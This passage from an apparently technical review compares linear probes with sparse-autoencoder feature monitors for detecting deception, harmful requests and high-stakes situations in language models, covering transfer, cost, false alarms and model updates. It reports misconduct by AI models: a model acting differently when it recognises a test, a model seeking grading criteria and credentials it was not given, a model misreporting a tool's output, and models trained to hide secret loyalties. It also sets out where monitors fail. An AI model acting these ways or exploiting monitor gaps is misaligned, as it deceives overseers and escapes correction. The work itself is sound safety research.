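The probe's mean AUROC was 0.916, compared with more than 0.99 on new synthetic prompts. Although it was trained only on synthetic text, its results were much steadier than the deception probes'. On the mental-health posts, however, it did worse than nearly all the language-model monitors, and it raised false alarms on short remarks without context, such as "What's the schedule?" On ToolACE, it missed cases that depend on how someone uses the model, such as quoting a share price, which is routine unless a trading company is acting on the answer.

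The result also held on smaller models, with a mean of 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B. When *Probing and Steering* rebuilt the high-stakes probe on Llama-3.1-8B, its best result on the Anthropic conversations was 0.774, compared with about 0.95 for McKenzie and colleagues with the 70-billion-parameter model. *Probing and Steering* suggests that model size explains the difference. But using a smaller model lowered McKenzie and colleagues' mean by only 0.03, so differences in training data and method probably matter as well.

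A broad label covers different dangers by grouping them together. A probe for high-stakes situations doesn't have to transfer from medicine to crime, because the training data already includes both under that label. But a broad label is also vaguer. People who labelled the same test examples agreed 78% of the time overall, and only 58% of the time on Aya Redteaming. The label also describes the situation instead of the model's conduct, so a good answer to a medical emergency is a positive example, while a lie about something trivial is a negative one.

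McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of examples from several deception datasets to check how stakes relate to deception. Deception was more common at higher stakes in AI Liar and in sandbagging, but had no clear relationship with stakes in MASK or Roleplaying. In a dataset where the model can hide a possible rule violation from an auditor, deception became less common as the stakes rose. The team compared labels rather than testing the probe, but even a probe that reproduced the stakes labels perfectly would be an unreliable detector of deception. They recommend combining the stakes probe with probes for deception and other specific concepts.

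They add that the high-stakes probe could serve as a first filter with a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%. A second monitor would then have to read at least a fifth of all harmless conversations. This setup makes sense if the second monitor can tell many kinds of harm apart.

### Reusing a dictionary and reusing a monitor

A shared dictionary seems well suited to this problem because its features are available to every task, but it doesn't by itself let a monitor for one behaviour catch another. An engineer who has a monitor for sandbagging and wants one for invented sources can skip training new features, but still has to build a new monitor from the existing ones. Reusing the sandbagging monitor would mean keeping its features, weights and threshold, which works only if those features are also active when the model invents a source.

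The answer depends on how the dictionary divides up the activations. Suppose a model has three perpendicular directions of length 1: $s$ for deception in general, $u$ for following an instruction and $v$ for responding to an incentive. An instructed lie has the activation $s + u$ and a spontaneous one has $s + v$. These activations have a cosine similarity of 0.5, close to what Luikham measured.

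If the dictionary has a separate feature for each direction, a monitor that uses only the feature for $s$ gives both lies a score of 1, which is what advocates of dictionaries hope for. A probe with weights $s + u$, learned from instructed lies, gives the instructed lie a score of 2 and the spontaneous lie a score of 1, so a threshold set on instructed lies could easily miss spontaneous ones.

The sparsity penalty, however, favours one combined feature for each kind of lie, as it did for phishing in the example of feature absorption. If the encoder reads along the direction of the combined feature, the instructed-lie feature has a raw strength of 1.41 on an instructed lie and 0.71 on a spontaneous one. With a JumpReLU threshold of 1, the feature is inactive on spontaneous lies, and a monitor built on it transfers worse than the probe. A monitor built from a general dictionary may therefore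 not be general itself.

Few published studies seem to have tested whether a monitor for one behaviour can catch another. In the comparison by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, dictionary features had no advantage. Moustafa and colleagues ran a more detailed test on Gemma-2-27B. They trained the same classifiers on raw activations and on a dictionary of 131,072 features, using examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration. They then tested the classifiers on four other kinds of deception from the Liars' Bench benchmark. The table shows AUROC for logistic regression.

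| What the model does in the test set | Raw activations | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Gives wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denies having hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Features did not improve transfer on any of the four test sets. The paper reports that they helped some other classifiers on the last two, but those gains were at most 0.01 AUROC. Most of the results are near or below chance, so the experiment is weak evidence about which representation is better for a monitor that works.

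Moustafa and colleagues also trained classifiers on labelled examples from each test set, after adding a question about whether the last reply was deceptive. These classifiers scored 0.92, 0.77, 0.61 and 0.79 with raw activations and 0.92, 0.78, 0.61 and 0.76 with dictionary features, so the dictionary preserved nearly all the information they could use. The dictionary was therefore reusable with new labels and the extra question, but the monitor trained on other lies was not.

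Even a dictionary could be limited in its reuse by the choice of layer, because it usually reads only one layer. *Probing and Steering* selected layer 12 of 32 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes. A dictionary at layer 20 might still serve all three, since deception could be read almost perfectly from that layer on familiar data. The choice can matter more on unfamiliar data. In Moustafa and colleagues' tests on another model, moving logistic regression from an early layer to a later one raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 on one test set but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on another.

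The classifiers in that experiment could use every feature, so it did not test whether a few well-chosen ones would transfer better. To find out, a team could select features for one kind of deception by their descriptions, fix the weights and threshold, and run the monitor on the other kinds. Recording each feature's strength separately would show which ones stay active from one kind to another. Any that did would represent what those kinds of deception have in common, which the probes have so far captured only by accident.

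## What readable features reveal about a monitor and its data

A feature monitor that is no more accurate than a probe could still be useful if people can read its features, because they can then see why it raises alarms and whether its training data contains a fault. Even researchers who found that features did not improve accuracy have reported some success in using them this way. However, ordinary probes reveal many of the same faults.

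### Reading the weights

A logistic regression on features has one weight per feature, so an engineer can sort the features by weight and start with the largest. The sign of the weight shows whether a feature pushes the score towards "harmful" or "harmless". The engineer can find out what a feature detects by reading the texts in which it is most active, including texts from the monitor's own training set. If a feature looks irrelevant, the engineer can set its strength to zero everywhere, retrain the classifier and compare the results.

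*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a standard test of dictionaries based on this last step. Researchers take short biographies and keep only, for example, those of male professors and female nurses, so that a classifier trained to recognise the profession can rely on gender. They then set the features that carry gender to zero, retrain the classifier, and test it on biographies in which gender no longer predicts the profession. The better the classifier does, the more cleanly the dictionary has separated gender from profession. In this test the researchers know the fault in advance, but with real data someone has to find it first.

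### Faults in the training data

Bricken and colleagues found the academic-formatting pattern in their bioweapons data by looking at the prompts that activated the classifier's most important features. One feature with a large negative weight was active on instructions such as keeping to a word limit or using italic headings. It was active on 10% to 15% of prompts in three of the synthetic datasets, and a large majority of those prompts were harmless.

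The classifier on raw activations relied on the same pattern, but its largest individual weights did not show this. They were associated with polite thanks, which had much less effect on either classifier.

When the team removed the formatting feature and retrained, accuracy fell on most of the test sets. It held up on two of the synthetic sets and stayed about the same on the human-written prompts, which are probably the best guide to real use. The drops elsewhere don't necessarily justify keeping the feature, because a classifier that uses an accidental pattern scores higher on test sets that contain the same pattern. It was therefore easier to find the fault than to show that fixing it improved the monitor. Other features may also have partly replaced the removed one, as happened when Fomin removed shortcuts from a classifier on Llama.

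Smith and colleagues found a similar problem in an early version of their harmful-intent data. One of the best features for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to detect question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, but the harmful ones were all instructions, so a classifier could do well by treating every question as safe. The team corrected this and the formatting differences mentioned earlier before training its probes. They doubted they would have noticed the lack of harmful questions using only probes, unless they had read through the data by hand.

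Kantamneni and colleagues found faults in two public datasets. One of them is used to test whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. A single feature reached an AUROC of 0.82 on this task, although it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers then compared the texts' final tokens and found that machine-written texts more often ended with a full stop and human-written ones with a space. A probe that uses only the last token would almost certainly learn this difference.

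The second dataset, CoLA, labels English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature that seemed to detect bad grammar often disagreed with the labels, and the feature was usually right. For example, CoLA labels "He will can go" as grammatical. The researchers had three language models classify 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict contradicted 25% of the labels. In a similar check by the dataset's creators, native speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels, so some of the 25% may be mistakes by the language models.

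On the corrected labels, this single feature was about as accurate as a 128-feature probe or logistic regression on raw activations. On the mislabelled sentences alone, the feature did best and logistic regression did much worse. The two trained classifiers had learned from the wrong labels, whereas the dictionary had learned its directions without labels. But if overall accuracy was about equal, the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences, so it is more useful for checking the labels than for replacing the classifier.

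### Finding the same faults with a probe

After using features to find both faults, Kantamneni and colleagues checked whether an ordinary probe would also have revealed them. For CoLA, they listed the sentences labelled grammatical that logistic regression most confidently classified as ungrammatical. Most of these were ungrammatical, and one of the top five was also in the feature's top five. For the ChatGPT data, they ran the trained probe over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and listed the tokens with the highest average scores. Most were punctuation, but the list also included the letter Q and the start-of-text marker, so a person still had to recognise the pattern.

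This weakens the case for dictionaries considerably, but the researchers still see two advantages in features.

Readable features can show several separate reasons for a monitor's score, while a probe combines them into one direction. Suppose a probe for machine-written text gives a full stop a score of 3 and the word "moreover" a score of 1, and both patterns are accidents of the training data. If the collection contains enough kinds of punctuation, they will fill the top of the probe's ranked list of tokens, and "moreover" will be too far down for anyone to notice. A monitor with a separate feature for each pattern shows both in its list of weights. An engineer with only a probe could find "moreover" by correcting the punctuation problem and retraining, but would have to repeat this for each hidden pattern.

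The second advantage is that the tools already exist. Neuronpedia, a public website, holds descriptions of features from many dictionaries, along with the texts that activate them. The dictionary doesn't even have to belong to the monitored model. Smith and colleagues point out that an engineer can run training data through a smaller model with a public dictionary, such as Gemma 2, find faults in the data, and then train a probe on a larger model. The engineer gets a readable account of the data and keeps the probe, which is the more accurate monitor. This may be the most practical use of features for a team that has already decided to deploy probes, although it shows only what a probe could learn from the data, so the team still has to test what the probe did learn.

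A language model could also read the data and report what looks wrong. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* compares this approach with a feature-based method on texts in which researchers had planted small correlations, such as many emojis in Croatian text. The feature-based method looks for pairs of features that occur together more often than chance would predict, and drops pairs with similar descriptions because those are expected to occur together. It recovered the planted correlations. A language model that read the texts in batches of 1,000 found them inconsistently, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the dataset.

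Language models may do better with a more structured task. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes yes-or-no rules that a computer can run on any text. The rules are meant to capture accidental patterns, and a further step tests whether each pattern affects the classifier. People can read these rules without relying on a dictionary's descriptions.

### When a description is wrong

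Those descriptions are often less reliable than the examples behind them. Kantamneni and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the best single feature for each of their tasks. Some of the results appear below.

| Task | AUROC | Description of the best feature | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this historical figure male? | 0.892 | References to female individuals | The description fits, with the sign reversed |
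| Is this news story fake? | 0.968 | Conspiracy theories and secretive organisations | A sensible clue, but not falsehood itself |
| Does this concern Italy? | 0.989 | Names of researchers and scientific authors | The description is wrong or incomplete |
| Did this headline appear under Obama? | 0.782 | Strings of numbers, often mathematical | An accidental pattern in the data |
| Is this news article on a given topic? | 0.988 to 0.991 | Mathematical or programming notation | The feature tracks the length of the text |

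Of the features in the last three rows, the one for Italy may be a good basis for a monitor, but the other two should worry anyone who wants to use them. An engineer who read only the descriptions would find all three equally puzzling. A high score from an apparently unrelated feature can mean that either the data or the description is faulty, and finding out which requires further tests.

The punctuation feature had the same problem. Its automatic description was "statistical or numerical data and measurements", which does not mention full stops. The researchers found the fault by looking at where the feature was active and then counting the final tokens. If they had trusted the description, they might have concluded that ChatGPT writes more about statistics.

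One way to catch bad descriptions is to test them on texts where the feature is weakly active or inactive as well as on its strongest examples. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this by sorting documents into groups by the feature's highest strength in each, with a separate group for documents where it is inactive. A small language model from Google is given 10 documents from across the groups and writes a description of at most 20 words. The model then uses the description to predict the group of each of 50 documents. The description's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true groups, which is 1 if their orders match exactly and about 0 if the description is no help.

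Even an accurate description may be too vague. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalyzes 722 features that people had described by hand and reports that 82.1% of them shared their description with at least one other feature. "Plural nouns" alone described 101 features. If two features with the same description have opposite weights in a monitor, the description cannot explain why. The 82.1% figure probably overstates the problem for a monitor that reads one layer, because the 722 features came from many layers of two language models, and a model may well represent the same thing at several layers. The 101 "plural nouns" features, for example, came from 18 layers.

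A feature can also match its description on the best examples but miss the same meaning in other words. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that this is systematic in TopK dictionaries, especially with rare features. Features that barely rank among the $k$ strongest on a token are the most likely to fail. Many of the features a safety team wants are presumably rare, so the team should include paraphrases when it tests a description. How strict the test should be depends on the description. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature for a particular word doesn't have to activate when that word is replaced, but a feature for a grammatical pattern should still activate with different words.

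Training a second dictionary can help an engineer decide which features to trust. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares features that reappear after retraining from a different random start with those that don't. Descriptions of the recurring features better predicted whether a new passage would activate them, and the share with perfect scores was about 4.5 times as high as for the unstable features. The unstable features tended to respond to punctuation and word fragments. A recurring feature can still have a misleading description, so retraining can only supplement a test on labelled text.

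### Readability and accuracy

A list of 1,000 weighted features is readable in principle, but no one will study every entry. Bricken and colleagues tried a simpler classifier, a decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. In their feature-based trees, each question is whether a feature is active. A simplified two-level tree used three features, for dangerous pathogens, for spreading something through the air and for keeping a pathogen viable. A biologist who knows nothing about classifiers could tell from that tree what it would miss.

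The researchers' trees had five levels, which allows up to 31 questions, but were still less accurate than logistic regression. Trees trained on features outperformed trees trained on raw activations, as one would expect if individual features carry meaning and individual entries of an activation mostly don't. The researchers recommend a tree when ease of understanding matters more than performance, which could suit a team that has to justify each alarm to an outside reviewer.

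They also tried giving up some readability for accuracy. Where features did worse than raw activations, they trained a second classifier on the reconstruction error and gave its prediction to the feature classifier as an additional input. This closed the gap, but nobody can read the extra input. Surprisingly, the classifier trained on the error alone performed about as well as the one trained on features. The team suspects that the sparsity penalty makes feature strengths too small, which leaves a trace of every active feature in the error. A monitor that includes the extra input could rely heavily on it, so the list of weighted features would explain less of the monitor's verdict than it seems to.

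### Searching for problems that nobody labelled

In all these cases the engineer already had a question, such as whether a prompt is harmful. A dictionary may be more valuable when nobody knows what to ask. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this difference explains the mixed record of sparse autoencoders. In the experiments where dictionaries lost to simpler methods, researchers chose a concept beforehand and used the dictionary to detect it or steer a model with it. In the successful ones, they used the dictionary to find concepts they had not specified. For instance, one project used features to generate possible explanations for why people click on a headline. In another, features of chatbot replies helped explain which replies human raters preferred. The researchers found that raters preferred some toxic replies, which matters because ratings like these are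 used to train language models.

Unreliable features do less damage in this kind of work than in a monitor, because a researcher can check what they suggest. If a feature suggests that headlines about protest attract readers, the researcher can label the headlines directly and test the claim, and then no longer needs the feature. A monitor has no such check unless somebody adds one. But the check only removes false leads. If the dictionary has no feature for a problem, or the feature stays inactive, the researcher has nothing to check and will not know that anything is missing.

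Peng and colleagues acknowledge another view, that the most important problems involve concepts people can already name. This is true of much of safety monitoring. A company that wants to block help with biological weapons knows what it is looking for, so the possibility of finding unknown problems gives it little reason to prefer features.

The argument applies better to audits of new models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a 2025 report on the company's tests of that model, describes a search without a preset list of concepts. Researchers trained one dictionary on a snapshot from late in training, then measured which features became more active between an early snapshot and the final model on several sets of test scenarios. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" rose the most on two of the four sets designed to tempt the model into misconduct, and was among the top five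 on the other two. There was little change on ordinary documents. The model had apparently learned to represent the test scenarios as artificial.

This mattered because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. When the researchers suppressed this and related representations, misaligned behaviour became more common in some scenarios, though it never exceeded the level seen in Anthropic's earlier models. An audit based only on the model's behaviour could therefore have overestimated its alignment.

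The search relied partly on the researchers' judgment. The ten features that rose most on one test set also included JavaScript syntax, word fragments and document formatting, so the researchers had to decide which features were interesting. They replaced the automatic descriptions of the ones they selected with their own. They also already had a reason to suspect this problem, since the model had been mentioning more and more often that it was being tested. The dictionary therefore did not discover the problem on its own, but it did show that the problem went beyond the model's remarks.

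The features were also poor monitors of the problem they had helped to reveal. Their activation strengths only weakly predicted whether the model would say it was in a test or whether it would misbehave. The search found no features for deception or secrecy, but Anthropic cautions that this does not rule out deception.

### Features in later audits

By 2026 Anthropic was also using features as monitors during training, according to its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Researchers used automatically generated pairs of contrasting texts to help choose features for concepts including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and added others they had noticed while investigating individual transcripts. The system flagged a transcript if any feature's highest strength was in the top 1% of a reference set. False alarms add up across features, so the flags needed heavy filtering.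 Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

Some of the remaining cases were informative. In one, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched a computer's files for the criteria by which its work would be graded. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while it planned this. Probably nobody had collected examples of that situation to train a probe. Still, most of the procedure started from concepts that people had listed, with the contrasting texts as labels, so it is closer to a set of feature monitors than to an open search.

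Der, Kamath and Thompson write in *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers at Anthropic typically start with transcripts whose behaviour worries them, then look for the features active in those transcripts. The features help explain a problem the researchers have already noticed, and can then help them find more cases of it, including cases that look different on the surface.

Readable features can be relevant to a model's behavior and still suggest the wrong explanation for it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a test in which a software tool returned 492 as the answer to a problem, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. Features for deception were active, which suggested that the model meant to mislead the user. But when the researchers traced how the model had produced the number, they found that it had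 already worked out 491 while reading the problem and had used that result instead of the tool's. The deception features became active after the model gave the number, perhaps because it then recognized that its report was false.

A feature's effect on the model may be equally hard to guess. In the Mythos Preview work, one feature for unsafe and risky code was active while the model searched for passwords and access tokens it had not been given. Strengthening that feature made the search less likely, because the model more often stopped and refused. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the act and the idea that the act is bad. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever this feature is active could therefore flag a model that is about to refuse as well as one that is about to break a rule.

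These cases don't show how often features find problems that other methods would miss. *AuditBench* (2026) gives a more systematic comparison. Researchers gave each of its 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Tools that read the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent the model many varied prompts and read its replies.

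That result seriously challenges the argument from unknown problems, because the agent did not know in advance which behaviour to look for. The result may depend partly on how well the agent could use each tool. The test also favours prompting in one respect, since a persistent questioner can find a behaviour that the model shows in response to some prompt. If a model behaved well throughout an audit and badly afterwards, its replies would contain much less evidence of the problem. Features might add more in that case, provided that the dictionary has the right ones and somebody thinks to look at them.

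## The cost of many monitors and of each new model

A team that wants to watch for cyberattacks, fraud, deception and dozens of other problems has to build, run and maintain a monitor for each one. A dictionary could reduce this work, because the team trains it once and every monitor can use it. How much it helps depends on how much work it removes from each task, and on how many of the monitors still work when the company updates its model.

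### When a dictionary pays for itself

Let $p$ be the cost of building and testing one probe, $f$ the cost of building and testing one feature monitor from an existing dictionary, and $F$ the cost of the dictionary itself. For $N$ tasks, probes cost $Np$ and feature monitors cost $F + Nf$. If $f$ is smaller than $p$, the dictionary is cheaper once

$$N > \frac{F}{p - f}$$

If $f$ is at least $p$, the dictionary never saves work. Nobody seems to have published measurements of all three quantities, so the numbers below are invented. They assume a probe takes 50 hours of work and a dictionary takes 1,000.

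| Hours per feature monitor | Hours saved per task | Tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 40 | 10 | 100 |
| 45 | 5 | 200 |
| 50 or more | None | Never |

Both kinds of monitor need a definition of the target, labelled test examples and a threshold. This work is the same for both, so it cancels out of $p - f$. The difference is therefore the work of collecting training examples for a probe minus the work of finding and checking features.

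A k-sparse probe also needs training examples, so it saves labour only if it reaches the same accuracy with fewer of them. The earlier comparisons give little reason to expect this. Kantamneni and colleagues found that features gave no benefit on average when labels were scarce. With scarce labels on GPT-4o, prompted probing was generally better, and it needs no dictionary. Choosing features by their descriptions alone saves the most labour, but it is also the riskiest way to build a monitor.

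$F$ also includes a lot of computing. Training OpenAI's dictionary of 512,000 features for GPT-4o took about 144 billion tokens in all. The largest probe training set described earlier had 70,000 prompts. If each prompt were 500 tokens long, recording their activations would take 35 million tokens, so the dictionary took as many tokens as about 4,100 such probes. Dictionaries for small models can take far less computing. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on 2 billion tokens each, as many as 57 such probes would take.

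A team that uses an open model may find a public dictionary for it, such as those in Gemma Scope. $F$ is then close to zero, and the dictionary becomes worthwhile with the first task for which $f$ is smaller than $p$. A company with a private model has to pay for its own dictionary.

### The cost of running them

A linear probe computes one dot product per token, while encoding an activation into a dictionary takes one for every feature. The table shows how many multiplications this would take on Llama-3.1-8B. The model performs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, about one per weight.

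| Monitor | Multiplications per token | Share of the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 linear probe | 4,096 | 0.00005% |
| 20 linear probes | 82,000 | 0.001% |
| 1 feature monitor with 1,000 features | 4.1 million | 0.05% |
| 20 such monitors with no features in common | 82 million | 1% |
| A whole dictionary of 65,536 features | 268 million | 3.4% |
| A whole dictionary of 512,000 features | 2.1 billion | 26% |

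The rows for 1,000 features assume that the monitor can compute each feature separately. TopK doesn't allow this, because finding the $k$ strongest features means computing all of them. Tillman and Mossing trained their dictionary with TopK but switched to JumpReLU for monitoring. They used one threshold for all features, set so that an average of 64 were active per token. They also tried pooling the raw strengths with no sparsity rule, which worked about equally well. With either method, the monitor can skip computing the other 511,000 features.

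Memory use follows the same pattern. At two bytes per weight, an encoder for 512,000 features would need 4.2 gigabytes on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 8 megabytes for 1,000 features and 8 kilobytes for a probe. Copying the activations out of the model takes very little time for any of them. Gao timed this step on a model with 7 billion parameters and found no measurable delay for single requests and a delay of 0.067% when the model handled eight at once.

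Probes therefore need by far the least compute to run, but a monitor on selected features needs so little that compute should rarely decide the choice between them. Prompted probing needs more than either because each 40-token question passes through the whole model. On Llama-3.1-8B, this takes about 320 billion multiplications per question, while a 1,000-feature monitor needs about 4 billion for a 1,000-token passage. Encoding the whole dictionary makes sense mainly for a team that runs hundreds of feature monitors or wants to record every feature for later searches.

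### How false alarms add up

Because extra monitors cost so little to run, a team may be tempted to add more of them, but each one brings its own false alarms. If $N$ independent monitors each flag a share $q$ of harmless cases, the share that at least one of them flags is

$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

If 20 monitors each flag 0.1% of harmless cases and their errors are independent, together they flag about 2%. Real monitors are rarely independent, and the total can range from 0.1%, if all 20 flag the same cases, to exactly 2%, if no two flag the same case. Monitors that share a dictionary may flag the same harmless cases more often than separate probes do, which would reduce the total, but they may also miss the same attacks.

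Long conversations make the problem worse because each repeated check is another chance for a false alarm, as in Gao's example of a job with ten such chances. By the same formula, if each of the 20 monitors checked a conversation ten times, for 200 checks in all, about 18% of harmless conversations would trigger at least one false alarm, again assuming independence.

A team can start from the total it can accept and work backwards. To keep the total at 0.1% with 20 monitors, it could allow each one a false-positive rate of 0.005%. That means higher thresholds, which catch fewer real cases, and many more harmless examples to set them. By Gao's calculation, certifying a false-positive rate of at most $\alpha$ with 95% confidence takes at least

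$$m = \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

independent harmless cases. For a rate of 0.1%, that is about 3,000 cases, and for 0.005% it is about 60,000. All the monitors can use the same cases, so this cost doesn't grow twentyfold again. But the 95% confidence applies to each threshold separately. Among 20 thresholds certified in this way, one could easily allow more false alarms than intended.

Setting one threshold for the whole group of monitors may be better. When a case can trigger an alarm at several points, Gao takes the highest score in each harmless case and sets the threshold from those maxima. A team could extend this to several monitors by putting their scores on a common scale and taking the highest score from any of them. About 3,000 harmless cases would then be enough to certify a total false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Gao did not test this extension.

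Even a correctly calculated threshold can fail if the harmless cases change. In the experiment with planted instructions, Gao used 100 harmless cases to set a threshold meant to flag at most 10% of them. Each case covered ten attempts at the same task and counted as flagged if any harmless attempt raised an alarm. The monitor then flagged 14 of 75 new harmless cases (18.7%). If both sets had come from the same distribution, the chance of flagging that many would have been about 0.2%, so the new cases were almost certainly different in some way.

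In another of Gao's experiments, on agents that operate business software through a browser, the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874. The experiment had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold, fewer than the 29 needed for a false-positive rate of 10%. The procedure therefore set no threshold and raised no alarms. Reporting this as a false-positive rate of zero would have been misleading.

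### Keeping a probe when the model changes

New models arrive several times a year, and how much of the monitoring work a team has to redo for each one depends on the kind of label. Whether a prompt asks for help with a crime doesn't depend on the model, so the team can run its old labelled prompts through the new model and fit a new probe in little time. Labels for deception or hallucination describe the model's own replies, so the team has to collect and label replies from the new model.

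Probes may not even need refitting. Tsatsos found this by reusing base-model probes for harmful requests on two successors of each base model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model distilled by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Distillation here meant training the base model on answers from DeepSeek's stronger R1 model.

| Successor | Rotation of the direction from safe to unsafe prompts | Change in AUROC on XSTest | Change in AUROC on OR-Bench |
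|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 31° to 35° | −0.011 to +0.010 | −0.015 to +0.042 |
| Chat | 17° to 34° | −0.006 to +0.027 | +0.011 to +0.053 |

The probes' training data did not include OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound alarming. Refitting the probes on the successor models would have raised their AUROC on XSTest by another 0.006 to 0.033, so reusing them without refitting gave slightly worse results.

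Simple geometry helps explain why a rotation of 35 degrees does so little harm. Suppose safe and unsafe prompts form two equal round clouds in the space of activations, and training rotates the line between their centres by an angle $\theta$. The old probe then keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the clouds, which is 87% for a rotation of 30 degrees. If the full separation gave an AUROC of 0.92, the reduced one would still give 0.89. On the distilled models, the real probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. This is probably because part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score.

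The thresholds did not transfer as well as the rankings. At the same threshold, the probes flagged at most 42% of the alarming but harmless OR-Bench prompts on the base models, but up to 68% on the distilled ones. Thresholds transferred even less well between datasets. A threshold that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench on the base models. A team that reuses a probe should therefore expect to set its threshold again, using harmless cases from the new model and setting.

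Other monitors survive updates less well. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four tasks on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models in twelve ways. Some updates used quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Others used LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases after quantisation, 43% after LoRA, and 54% after fine-tuning an already quantised model.

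The damage also varied by task. These figures combine all the updates, including the mostly harmless quantisation.

| What the probe detects | Cases with a large drop | Median change in AUROC | Median change in detection at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 57% | −0.089 | −6.7 points |
| Harmful prompts | 36% | −0.024 | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations (synthetic) | 21% | −0.014 | −11.7 points |
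| Unsafe prompts in XSTest | 8% | −0.005 | −3.3 points |

The last row helps explain why the two studies differ. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, the most stable of Duan's four tasks, so its good result may not extend to other monitors. Tsatsos also chose the best layer for each probe, whereas Duan included layers as early as the fourth. The last column shows a more general danger. The high-stakes probes' AUROC barely fell, but at a strict threshold they caught about 12 percentage points fewer of the true cases.

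Most of the damage was repairable, because the information was still in the activations. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models, and fits a linear map $A$ that turns each new activation $x'$ into an approximation of the old one. The old probe then scores the mapped activation:

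$$w \cdot (A x') + b$$

In a smaller set of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and the map fixed all of them. Duan's standard for a repair was lenient, requiring only half of the lost AUROC to be regained, but the results were much better than that. The personal-data probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

One map per layer repairs every probe that reads that layer, so a team with 50 probes can share the work of making the maps across all of them, as it could with a dictionary. This weakens the argument that dictionaries save work. The team must still test each probe separately, because it needs labelled examples to tell whether the repair worked.

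### Moving a probe to an unrelated model

A linear map between an old model and its update is easy to fit because most of the weights are the same. Models from different developers may differ in activation length and number of layers. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) avoid this problem by describing each text in terms of its distances to a fixed set of other texts, called anchors.

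Suppose two models have activations with only two entries. In the first model, two anchors point at 0° and 90°, and a new text points at 30°. In the second, everything is rotated by 50°, so the anchors point at 50° and 140° and the text at 80°. A probe trained on the first model's raw activations would fail on the second. The angles between the text and the anchors are 30° and 60° in both models, so a probe that uses those angles as inputs would work on either.

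Real models differ by more than a rotation, and the method depends on their arranging texts in roughly similar ways. Bakker and Louizos used 300 or 600 anchors and joined the activations from all layers into one vector $g(x)$ before measuring the angles:

$$s(x, a_i) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x) \cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}\right)$$

An anchor-based monitor needs no labels for a new model, which only has to process the anchors once. The monitor takes more computation to run than an ordinary probe. With 600 anchors and the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, it needs about 79 million multiplications per token, roughly as many as 20 feature monitors.

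The table compares the AUROC of probes trained on the target model with that of probes transferred from another model. For each target, the researchers used the probe that had transferred best from the other labelled models.

| What the probe predicts | Trained on the same model | Moved within the main group of models | Moved to GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies to BeaverTails prompts | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.575 |
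| Unsafe replies to Toxic-chat prompts | 0.875 | 0.836 | 0.669 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 | 0.524 |

Within the main group, the probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC, averaged over each type of task. A probe for correct answers to general-knowledge questions scored 0.948 when moved from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion. A probe trained on the larger model scored 0.960. The losses were greater at a fixed false-positive rate of 10%, which is closer to how a monitor would work in practice.

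The last column shows that a moved probe can fail on a new model. GPT-OSS-20B is an open model from OpenAI, and neither it nor any close relative was in the main group. The BeaverTails figure is very uncertain because the newer models rarely gave unsafe replies. The maths result is a clearer failure, because a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 0.785, so the model contained information that the moved probe could not use. Probes for general-knowledge questions moved to the same model without difficulty, so success on one task does not show that a pair of models is compatible for every task. A team still needs labelled examples from the new model to check whether a moved probe works on a given task.

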